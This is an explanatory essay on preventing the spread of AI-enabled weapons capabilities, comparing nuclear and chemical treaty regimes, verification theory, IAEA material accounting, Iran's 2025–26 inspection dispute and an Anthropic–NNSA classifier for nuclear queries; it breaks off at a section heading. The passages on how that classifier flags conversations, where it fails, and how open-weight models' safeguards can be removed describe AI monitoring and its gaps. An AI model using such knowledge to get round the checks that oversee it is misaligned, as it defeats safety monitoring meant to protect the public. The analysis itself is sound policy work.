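# Preventing the spread of catastrophic AI capabilities: chemical, biological, nuclear and influence routes compared

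## What non-proliferation means and what makes a limit checkable

Non-proliferation is the effort to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to those who lack it. Governments developed the practice for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and have since signed treaties against biological and chemical weapons that use some of the same methods. The same concern now applies to artificial intelligence, because a capable enough model might help a government, or a handful of people, do mass harm by any of four routes: chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and influence operations. An influence operation, which armed forces call a psychological operation, is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does.

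*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are one narrow military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy, that software is hard to detect, and that companies play a much larger part in AI than they did in the early nuclear programmes. Hatz accepts these differences but defends the comparison, because discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. This is a fair reply, but it requires an explanation of why an arms control tool works where it does. The most useful explanation comes from political scientists who study treaties.

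### Three tools in one treaty

Non-proliferation is one kind of arms control, and people often confuse it with the others. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sorts the kinds by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Non-proliferation applies earliest and aims to keep others from getting the underlying technology. A ban, like the one on landmines, forbids the weapon but not the technology. Arms limitation allows the weapon but caps how many a state may hold, and some agreements restrict only its use in war. In disarmament, states give up weapons they already have.

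The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* covers non-proliferation and disarmament in separate articles. Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to hand them over or help other states make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to receive or build them. A state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Under Article VI, members promise to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. Non-proliferation has fared much better than disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) rates the treaty's non-proliferation record as impressive by historical standards, with far fewer nuclear-armed states than analysts in the 1960s thought possible.

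The treaty also contains the three tools of non-proliferation. The first is denial of supply. Article III bars members from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially made for producing it, to a state without the bomb unless the material comes under inspection. The second is the inspection system, called nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses accounting, seals, cameras and visits to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The third is a bargain in which states that forgo the bomb get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament.

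These tools depend on one another. Exporters can sell because inspectors will check, and states accept inspections partly because they get something in return. When that return looks small, the other tools become harder to sustain. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that the treaty's review conference ended that May without consensus, the third in a row to do so. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* attributes the failures to a bargain that looks increasingly one-sided.

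The tools also differ in whom they can reach. Only a government can accept a treaty's bargain or open its territory to inspectors, so the only tools left against a small group are denial and whatever policing its own government does.

### What an AI model could add, and what there is to control

A weapons effort needs knowledge, a plan, workable designs and a great deal of labour, and an AI model might supply some of each. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes general-purpose models that put specialist information in context faster than a web search and help troubleshoot laboratory work. Specialised models propose new molecules and proteins. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can combine these steps and do some of the work of skilled staff. In an influence operation, a model might do the writing, in any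 quantity and any language. AI does not supply the materials and equipment that a physical weapon requires, and experts disagree about how much the need for them still holds back a novice.

Nearly all of this help is dual use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful applications. The abilities that worry weapons experts also speed up drug discovery. That a model can provide some dangerous chemistry information is therefore weak evidence of the risk it poses, so researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. A typical uplift study gives one group the model and the internet and another group the internet alone, then compares how well they do. Laws and treaties restrict research on actual weapons, so the studies usually use harmless substitute tasks, and readers have to guess how well the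 results apply to weapons work.

How developers make a model determines what a government or a company could withhold. A neural network consists of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength expressed as a number. During training, an algorithm adjusts those numbers whenever the model makes mistakes. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same survey, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

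A company that keeps its model's weights private and sells access can monitor how customers use the model, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. These technical measures are called model safeguards. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. After release, its developer cannot monitor or recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Hatz's review notes that the nuclear field has no direct parallel to this risk. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models, so keeping today's best weights private probably delays the spread of a given ability by months.

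Training compute looks more promising to limit, since it requires large quantities of expensive hardware. But it has become a less reliable measure of what a model can do. According to the 2026 survey, a growing share of recent progress comes from refinements after the main training run and from extra computing power when the model is used.

### Telling uses apart, and the price of a closer look

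Verification means collecting and judging evidence, with or without inspectors, on whether a party is keeping to an agreed limit. According to CNAS, it depends on sufficient transparency, which a country's own intelligence services can provide for some weapons.

Almost every technology is dual use to some degree, including rockets and reactors, which treaties have limited with some success. Dual use alone doesn't explain why verification fails, though people often give it as the reason. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore split dual use into two properties that vary from one technology to the next.

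Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a harmful use of a technology from a peaceful one. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical features, how much of the production process the military and civilian versions share, where and how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one could become the other. When distinguishability is low, a cheater can work openly and claim to be doing ordinary business. The other side then needs more evidence before it can rely on the agreement, either from better intelligence or from more frequent inspections with wider access.

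Inspections can harm the inspected country by exposing military and commercial secrets. How much they expose depends on integration, meaning how deeply a technology reaches into the civilian economy and the armed forces. An inspector at a civilian nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector at a drone factory may learn the weak points of other military drones, the design secrets of commercial ones, and roughly how many drones the country could build in a war.

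Low distinguishability means that a deal needs more inspection, and high integration makes each inspection riskier. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to cope with either problem on its own.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Few obstacles; observation from outside may suffice | States rely on their own intelligence, or accept inspections within tight bounds |
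| **Low distinguishability** | Intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | The "dead zone": a deal needs inspections that states will refuse |

Missile silos belong in the top left corner, though long-range rockets did not start there. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the United States asked for extensive inspections of both. The Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them, while the military was putting its missiles into hardened silos. Silos have no civilian counterpart, and satellites can count them. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the arms talks of that decade.

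A fermenter is much harder to check than a missile silo. It is a tank for growing microbes, and manufacturers use it to make medicines, enzymes and food. From above, only the building's roof is visible, and inside, the tank looks much the same whatever has been growing in it. To find out what it was used for, an inspector would have to go through the company's samples and production records, which contain the trade secrets its competitors most want. Even then, the inspector might be unsure, because a clean tank is little evidence of what it held last month. And because so many industries use fermenters, a country would have to open a great many sites to inspection.

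Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 armament technologies and found almost no agreements in the dead zone. The exception was a biological weapons treaty with serious verification problems. This result calls for caution, because only five cases fall in that zone and Vaynman and Volpe did the coding themselves. They also hold everything else equal. Whether states want a limit at all is a separate question, and CNAS gives most weight to the weapon's usefulness in answering it.

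Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. They advise regulating what states do with it rather than what they possess, but concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic and concludes that verifying many AI agreements is likely feasible, although most of the methods still need years of research.

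### When the inspection is itself the threat

In earlier work on the underlying problem, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Andrew Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors may see more than the treaty requires. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could reach the same outcome more cheaply by agreeing to hold back. Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole reason they seldom do, because a state that wants others to believe it can let them in to look.

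They model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it, and that could respond with war or with arms of its own. A deal has to pass two tests. Under the transparency requirement, the watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating does not pay. Under the security requirement, what the watcher learns must not be so useful that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. With one term abbreviated, the transparency requirement is:

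δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is a state's gain from acquiring the weapon, relative to being caught and punished; λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period; and k is the cost of the effort. The left-hand side is what the cheat stands to lose. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or fighting. The cheat loses S if the effort succeeds, since a new weapon soon becomes obvious. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the watcher notices it with probability τ, and the cheat loses S in that case too. δ discounts the future.

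Suppose, as an invented example, that the cost of the effort is negligible and G is five times S. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, the watcher must be able to notice an unfinished effort at least 44 per cent of the time. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent and nothing else changes, that minimum rises to 71 per cent. AI could therefore weaken an old treaty even if its text stays the same. If AI makes secret efforts quicker or more likely to succeed, a level of monitoring that used to deter cheating no longer does.

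Coe and Vaynman also conclude that a limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a hidden weapon shifts the balance more when its owner was supposed to have none. Non-proliferation mostly involves limits of zero, so it needs relatively close monitoring.

The security requirement limits how much monitoring the inspected state can safely allow. A deal is possible only if monitoring within that limit is enough to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether the state was cheating, some level of it would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. In their model, then, agreements that need inspectors fail because inspections also reveal information that could endanger the inspected state.

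Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned in its attempts to overthrow the regime. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and that failure contributed to the 2003 war.

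The trade-off is milder for a state with a free press and civilian-run plants, which gives away less than a closed state whose army owns the sites. Negotiators can also ease it by choosing what to limit. A ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons concerns a small number of large, slow plants, while a ban on turning existing material into weapons could require visits to many military bases.

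The two papers differ in emphasis on the missile talks. Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets and say that better satellites contributed little. Coe and Vaynman use the talks to show what happens when a state becomes more confident in its ability to monitor from outside. Better monitoring and objects that are easier to identify both raise τ in the formula, but the distinction matters quite a lot for policy because designers can sometimes make an object easier to identify on purpose. Hatz cites a study by Hickey, which concludes from a 1987 missile treaty that making permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart may make verification possible later.

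Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that inspectors with enough access, such as the right to go anywhere at any time, will always catch cheating. That is plausible for missiles but looks doubtful for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can independently confirm, and that there is no comparable way to detect the harm an AI system might do before it happens. Research on interpreting a network's inner workings is not yet mature enough to settle a dispute. An inspector could have a complete copy of the weights, which is about as intrusive as an inspection gets, and still be unable to certify the AI system as harmless.

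### Five questions for any limit

These arguments reduce to five questions, which apply equally to a treaty, a company's policy or a proposal on any of the four routes.

- What does the limit control? It may be a material, a machine, a file, a quantity of computation or a kind of conduct. Large, rare and slow things are the easiest to watch.
- What trace does a violation leave? A silo is a hole in the ground that stays there for decades. Someone who copies model weights leaves the original exactly where it was.
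- Who can see the trace? Sometimes a satellite can, sometimes only an inspector or the company that runs the model, and sometimes nobody. A right to look may also go unused. The treaty against chemical weapons allows "challenge inspections" of a suspected violator, and none has ever taken place, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes.
- What else does looking reveal? The answer decides whether a state or a company will open its doors, and it can differ between two countries that have signed the same text.
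- What does AI change? It may give a would-be violator real uplift, or shorten a secret effort until the old monitoring is too slow. It may also leave the hard part of the work, and the trace which that part leaves, just as they were.

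## Nuclear weapons: inspected material, and what AI adds

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and the plants that make them are usually large and difficult to hide. International inspectors therefore focus on accounting for material, and much less on what a country's physicists know. How far AI weakens this system depends on whether it helps a state get the material or only helps it use material it already has.

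### The bargain and who gets inspected

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Members without nuclear weapons carry most of the burden of inspection, because each must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all the nuclear material in the country. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) offer only selected facilities for inspection and can withdraw material from it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects only particular facilities and items there. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the agency found no misuse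 of the material it inspected in any of these eight countries. This finding does not cover the weapons that seven of them openly have, or Israel's undeclared ones, because those lie outside the inspections.

The bargain also allows a state without the bomb to enrich uranium for reactor fuel, in a plant that could also produce material for a weapon. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use the political scientist Vipin Narang's term "hedging" for building up such abilities under the legal cover of a civilian programme while putting off the decision to make a weapon. Hedging is lawful as long as the material stays where the state says it is, so the bargain relies heavily on how well inspectors can check.

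### How nuclear safeguards work

A state declares its nuclear material and describes the layout of each plant. For a new plant, it must do this before any nuclear material goes in, and the IAEA uses the description to decide where to measure. The operator records all nuclear material that arrives, leaves or stays. Inspectors compare these records with the state's reports and take their own measurements. From time to time the operator takes stock, and the inspectors add what came in to the opening stock, then subtract what went out and the closing stock. The result should be zero, and any gap is called "material unaccounted for".

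Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera shows that nobody has touched it, inspectors can rely on their last measurement. They call this continuity of knowledge, and once they lose it, they have to measure everything again.

Environmental sampling lets inspectors detect nuclear material without relying on the state's records. They wipe surfaces and send the samples to laboratories that can identify microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles can last for years and turn up in places the state never declared.

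The agency also needs to decide how much missing material matters. Its unit is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from the critical mass. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, sets out how quickly the agency aims to detect that one significant quantity is missing.

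| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The deadlines roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon. To estimate that time, the agency assumes the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the process and has built all the non-nuclear components. Few states seeking nuclear weapons have been so well prepared. The agency may relax the deadlines for a state where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear activity.

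### Why accounting is not enough

Accounting works very well for items inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies, but much less well at plants that handle nuclear material as liquid or powder, where every recorded amount is a measurement with some error.

If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1 per cent, its yearly balance is uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 8 kg went missing, the shortfall would be well within the range of ordinary measurement error.

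The inspectors' real position is worse than this suggests, because they also have to avoid accusing innocent operators. Suppose they accept a false alarm in one balance out of twenty. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, they can raise the alarm only when the shortfall reaches about 132 kg, which is 1.645 times 80. A real loss of 132 kg would trigger that alarm only half the time, since measurement errors are as likely to mask part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing, the inspectors need the loss to be twice as large:

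3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. A loss of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this formula in 1990 to a plant planned for Rokkasho in Japan and got 246 kg, according to Lyman.

Taking stock more often lowers the threshold, because less plutonium passes through the plant between balances. With monthly balances, the threshold in the example falls to about 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities, and the plant would have to stop and measure everything twelve times a year. Reaching 8 kg with a yearly balance would require measurements about thirty times more precise.

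Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the plutonium industry, collected cases in which a plant's records did not match the plutonium it measured. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the gap had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator thought the missing powder was stuck inside the equipment, and the IAEA wanted to cut the equipment open to check. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked a solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months.

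Neither case was a theft. At Thorp, the accountants noticed the problem before the safety staff, who had several broken instruments. But a system meant to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month took most of a year to detect the loss of 190 kg. This is why the agency relies heavily on seals, cameras and checks of a plant's design, which can reveal that someone has moved material even when weighing it does not.

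### Iraq's undeclared programme

All these methods begin with what a state has declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running an extensive secret nuclear programme that safeguards had largely missed. Allison and Herzog name two gaps this exposed: undeclared sites, and purchases abroad that nobody had pieced together. North Korea's activities in the early 1990s raised similar doubts. An inspector could confirm that every entry in a country's declaration was correct without knowing whether the declaration was complete.

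The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform plan called Programme 93+2. Some of its measures fell within the agency's existing legal powers. For those that required new powers, the agency adopted a model text in 1997, the Additional Protocol, which states accept by separate agreement. A state that does so tells the agency more about its nuclear-related work and trade, and gives inspectors access to more places. In return, it can receive a "broader conclusion", the agency's finding that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. To reach that finding, the agency must see no sign of diversion from declared stocks, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country.

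The Protocol binds only states that consent to it, and the states that worry inspectors most have the least reason to consent. Lyman notes that the IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that, even where the Protocol applies, its extra powers could not ensure the discovery of every hidden site. Lyman also objects that a state with a broader conclusion may get fewer routine inspections, so the effort to find secret plants can come at the expense of careful accounting at known ones. This seems a fair worry for states with large plutonium plants, but Iraq's example suggests that secret plants are the greater danger elsewhere.

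### Iran in late 2026

Iran shows how much the inspection system can lose when inspectors cannot get in. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day. That day, Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign, later joined by the United States, that destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. Inspectors have never seen the new plant. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency admitted that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

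Access seemed to be recovering in November 2025, when the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. Then a second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said a memorandum between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, but Tehran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

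On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against. The stated reason, which predates both wars, was that Iran had not cooperated with an investigation into traces of uranium that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, while Iran says that its work has always been peaceful, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Environmental sampling gave the agency evidence that no declaration contained, but the agency could not make Iran explain it.

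The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that, as of mid-November, the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The IAEA aims to notice within a month if 25 kg of such material goes missing, but it had not been able to check Iran's stock for about seventeen months.

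Iran blames the bombing. It argues that the United States, as a member of the agency's board, will learn whatever the inspectors learn, with no guarantee that it would not use the information to plan new attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling and point out that no technical obstacle keeps the inspectors away. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was Iran's legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

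Iran's argument is convenient for a state that may be hiding something, but the danger Iran describes is also the one behind Coe and Vaynman's security requirement. Both an innocent government and a guilty one would have reason to make the argument after inspected sites had been bombed, so the refusal is weak evidence either way. Nuclear inspections usually reveal little sensitive information, but they lose that advantage when the plants themselves are the targets.

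### The failed review of 2026

The dispute over Iran also contributed to the failure of the treaty's review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026. Members hold these conferences about every five years and try to reach consensus on how the treaty is working. Arms Control Today traces much of the failure to one sentence in the final draft, which stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran refused to accept it and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities had been dropped from the draft. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no way to reconcile the two countries' positions and never put the draft forward for adoption.

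Besides the problem of Iran, the five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, and Chatham House partly blames their resistance. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, warned them afterwards not to assume that other countries would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep theirs. AI hardly figured in the outcome. Arms Control Today says in its summary of a later article, *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), that the conference failed to address how AI and nuclear weapons affect each other.

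A failed review does not change members' legal duties, and inspectors kept working under the same agreements. The two previous failures also arose from specific disputes, over a proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East in 2015 and a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation in 2022. But members lose a way to update the system, and the next conference is not until 2031, so any new rule on AI will probably have to come from somewhere else.

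### The case that material is still the barrier

Enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes large installations or gives off detectable emissions. Assembling a weapon from finished material can happen in a small laboratory and is very hard to observe, as Allison and Herzog explain. Inspectors therefore concentrated on the material. By the same reasoning, some people have looked for a bottleneck for AI in advanced computer chips.

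Much of the technical advice an AI model could give therefore concerns a stage that nuclear safeguards never covered well. The IAEA sets its deadlines on the assumption that a state has already solved every problem except obtaining the material. If a model helped a government with weapon design, that government would come closer to fitting the assumption. The warning time might shrink in practice, because real proliferators have usually been less capable than the IAEA assumes, but the rules would not need rewriting for that reason.

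Experts consulted for *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reached a similar view. The year-long study, which a US defence agency paid for, combined a survey of weapons specialists with interviews and a workshop, and looked five to ten years ahead. Its nuclear chapter is titled "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", meaning that AI may speed up work for those who can already do it without opening the field to newcomers. One reason is that AI can directly help only with those parts of a weapons programme that someone has turned into data or automated. Bajema and Zarka also stress that an actor has to want a weapon, and that intent does not automatically grow with ability.

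The survey reports expert judgement rather than test results, and it predates the AI models of 2026. Its conclusions based on the physical difficulty of making the material are less outdated than those based on what models could do in 2025.

A small group faces a still higher barrier, because it has no realistic way to produce the material and would have to steal it or receive it from a state. Lyman points out that the IAEA has no formal authority over such threats. Each government is responsible for guarding the material, and a timely warning is of little use if the thieves have already disappeared. AI advice might matter to a group that did obtain material, so the physical security of existing stocks becomes more important as models improve.

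### The case that AI makes hiding easier

Allison and Herzog disagree with the reassuring view. Their best argument is that if AI can replace some of the scarce specialists in a nuclear programme, a state might make more of its equipment at home, using 3D printing and other flexible manufacturing, and buy less abroad. Suspicious purchases have been one of the main ways intelligence agencies discover secret programmes, and export controls cannot stop a state from using parts it makes itself. A programme with fewer staff and smaller workshops would also be harder to detect by satellite.

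No company has a reason to train a model for weapons work, but companies compete to make general models better at mathematics, coding and science, and those skills carry over to weapons work. Allison and Herzog cite the contrary view of the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to integrate AI into nuclear programmes, as they struggled with earlier technologies. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is already so common that most governments will have people who know how to use it.

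To organise the argument they define a simple index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is a proliferator's ability to evade detection at time t, and D is the world's ability to detect it. They set P at 20 and D at 50 at the start, so the index begins at −30 and detection starts ahead. P then follows an S-shaped curve, with rapid early growth, while D rises in occasional jumps. If P doubled twice, it would reach 80, and D would have to rise by 60 per cent to match it.

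The scores have no units, and the shape of the two curves largely determines the result, so the index cannot show that detectors will lose. Allison and Herzog describe it as a way to structure the discussion, not a forecast. The history behind the curves is more persuasive. In two cases, detection improved only after something had gone badly wrong. The Additional Protocol followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, and better analysis of trade data followed the exposure of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network sold nuclear technology abroad.

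Both sides accept that nuclear material is the bottleneck, but they disagree about whether AI can shrink the plant and supply chain needed to produce it. If it can, secret weapons programs become more likely to succeed, and in Coe and Vaynman's formula even a modest rise in that chance requires much closer monitoring. So far this argument is about what AI might do, though a government would have good reasons to keep any success secret.

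### AI on the inspectors' side

Inspectors have begun to use AI too. According to Allison and Herzog, the IAEA is applying machine learning to remote monitoring, where software can scan camera footage and flag anything unusual. The body preparing to monitor the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from explosions, and intelligence agencies use it to look for illicit purchases in shipping and financial records. Programs that search satellite images for hidden nuclear plants have shown some early promise, but they struggle when a state disguises a site.

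The agency adopts such tools slowly. A promising algorithm can go unused for years while officials argue about sovereignty, commercial secrets or how to prove that it works. And software can only analyse what inspectors can collect. In Iran the agency can no longer track the uranium, and a better program for reviewing camera footage would not change that.

### A classifier for nuclear questions

Companies that run AI models can see what people ask the models, while inspectors cannot. In April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, began trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's models. The agency did this in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

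After a year of this testing, Anthropic and the NNSA began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they did it. Neither could share everything with the other, because some of the NNSA's knowledge was classified and Anthropic's users' conversations were private. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs with a low enough level of secrecy to share, and Anthropic built the classifier from the list. To test it, Anthropic generated artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

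The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right on 96.2 per cent of all prompts. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, so if there were close to 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true rate of 3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 false flags in 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear topics.

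In 2025 Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of its real traffic. It produced false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging people who were only discussing current affairs. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic testing staff who were sending deliberately suspicious prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real use, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

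The method is much better suited to individuals who ask a commercial chatbot for help than to governments. A state with a secret programme would have little reason to use an American company's service when it could run an open-weight model on its own computers. Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA, but each company decides whether to do so.

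## Chemical weapons: an inspected ban, and AI that can design toxic molecules

Chemical weapons have no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce material that every weapon needs and that inspectors can weigh. Many of the ingredients have ordinary uses, and the equipment looks similar to that in other chemical plants. Governments nevertheless agreed on a complete ban, with regular inspections of private industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bars all of them from developing, making, holding, transferring or using chemical weapons, with no privileged group like the five nuclear-weapon states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that members comply.

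### A ban on purposes

The treaty defines chemical weapons as all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, except those intended for permitted purposes such as industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. Under this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, even a substance unknown when the treaty was written is a chemical weapon if someone intends to poison people with it.

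Intent is hard to inspect, so the treaty adds a test that outsiders can apply. The types and quantities of chemicals must fit the peaceful purpose their owner claims. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's National Authority for the convention, calls this an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent test. For example, a government that says it is making pesticide would need to explain why it holds far more of an ingredient than its pesticide plants could use.

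Riot control agents show how the criterion works. Police may use them against a crowd, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) notes that samples from Ukrainian battlefields have several times contained such an agent. It also discusses a toxin, originally from a frog, that five European governments concluded in February 2026 had been used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory.

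### What the inspectors check

The treaty defines its ban by purpose, so it uses three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to determine what factories must report. The schedules sort chemicals by the danger they pose and by how much industry needs them.

| | What it contains | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use, including the nerve agent sarin and the toxin ricin | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection, under strict inspection |
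| **Schedule 2** | Chemicals with some peaceful uses that industry does not make in large quantities | Companies report production and use above set amounts; inspectors visit the larger plants |
| **Schedule 3** | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities but that could serve as weapons or ingredients | Companies report production above higher amounts; inspections are lighter |

Governments collect the figures from their companies and send them to the OPCW every year. They must also declare large plants that make other organic chemicals, because many of these plants could switch to making dangerous ones. Inspectors then visit some of the sites to check that the declarations are right and that no Schedule 1 chemical is present where it should not be.

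Inspectors reach only a small share of industrial sites each year. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, and in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) the UK government called for restoring the annual number of industry inspections to 241. Even at that rate, an average site would be inspected about once every twenty years. The OPCW visits riskier plants more often, but the routine system is better at keeping honest companies careful than at finding a hidden programme.

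Challenge inspections are meant for hidden programmes. Any member can demand one at any place on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. Under a procedure called managed access, the accused state may shield papers and equipment unrelated to the accusation. Managed access is a sensible answer to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors may learn too much.

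No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal some of its intelligence, and would look foolish if the inspectors arrived too late and found nothing. It might also face a demand for an inspection in return. The OPCW cannot start a challenge inspection itself. Allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war seriously concerned Arias, but he told the council that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

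### Destroying the declared stockpiles

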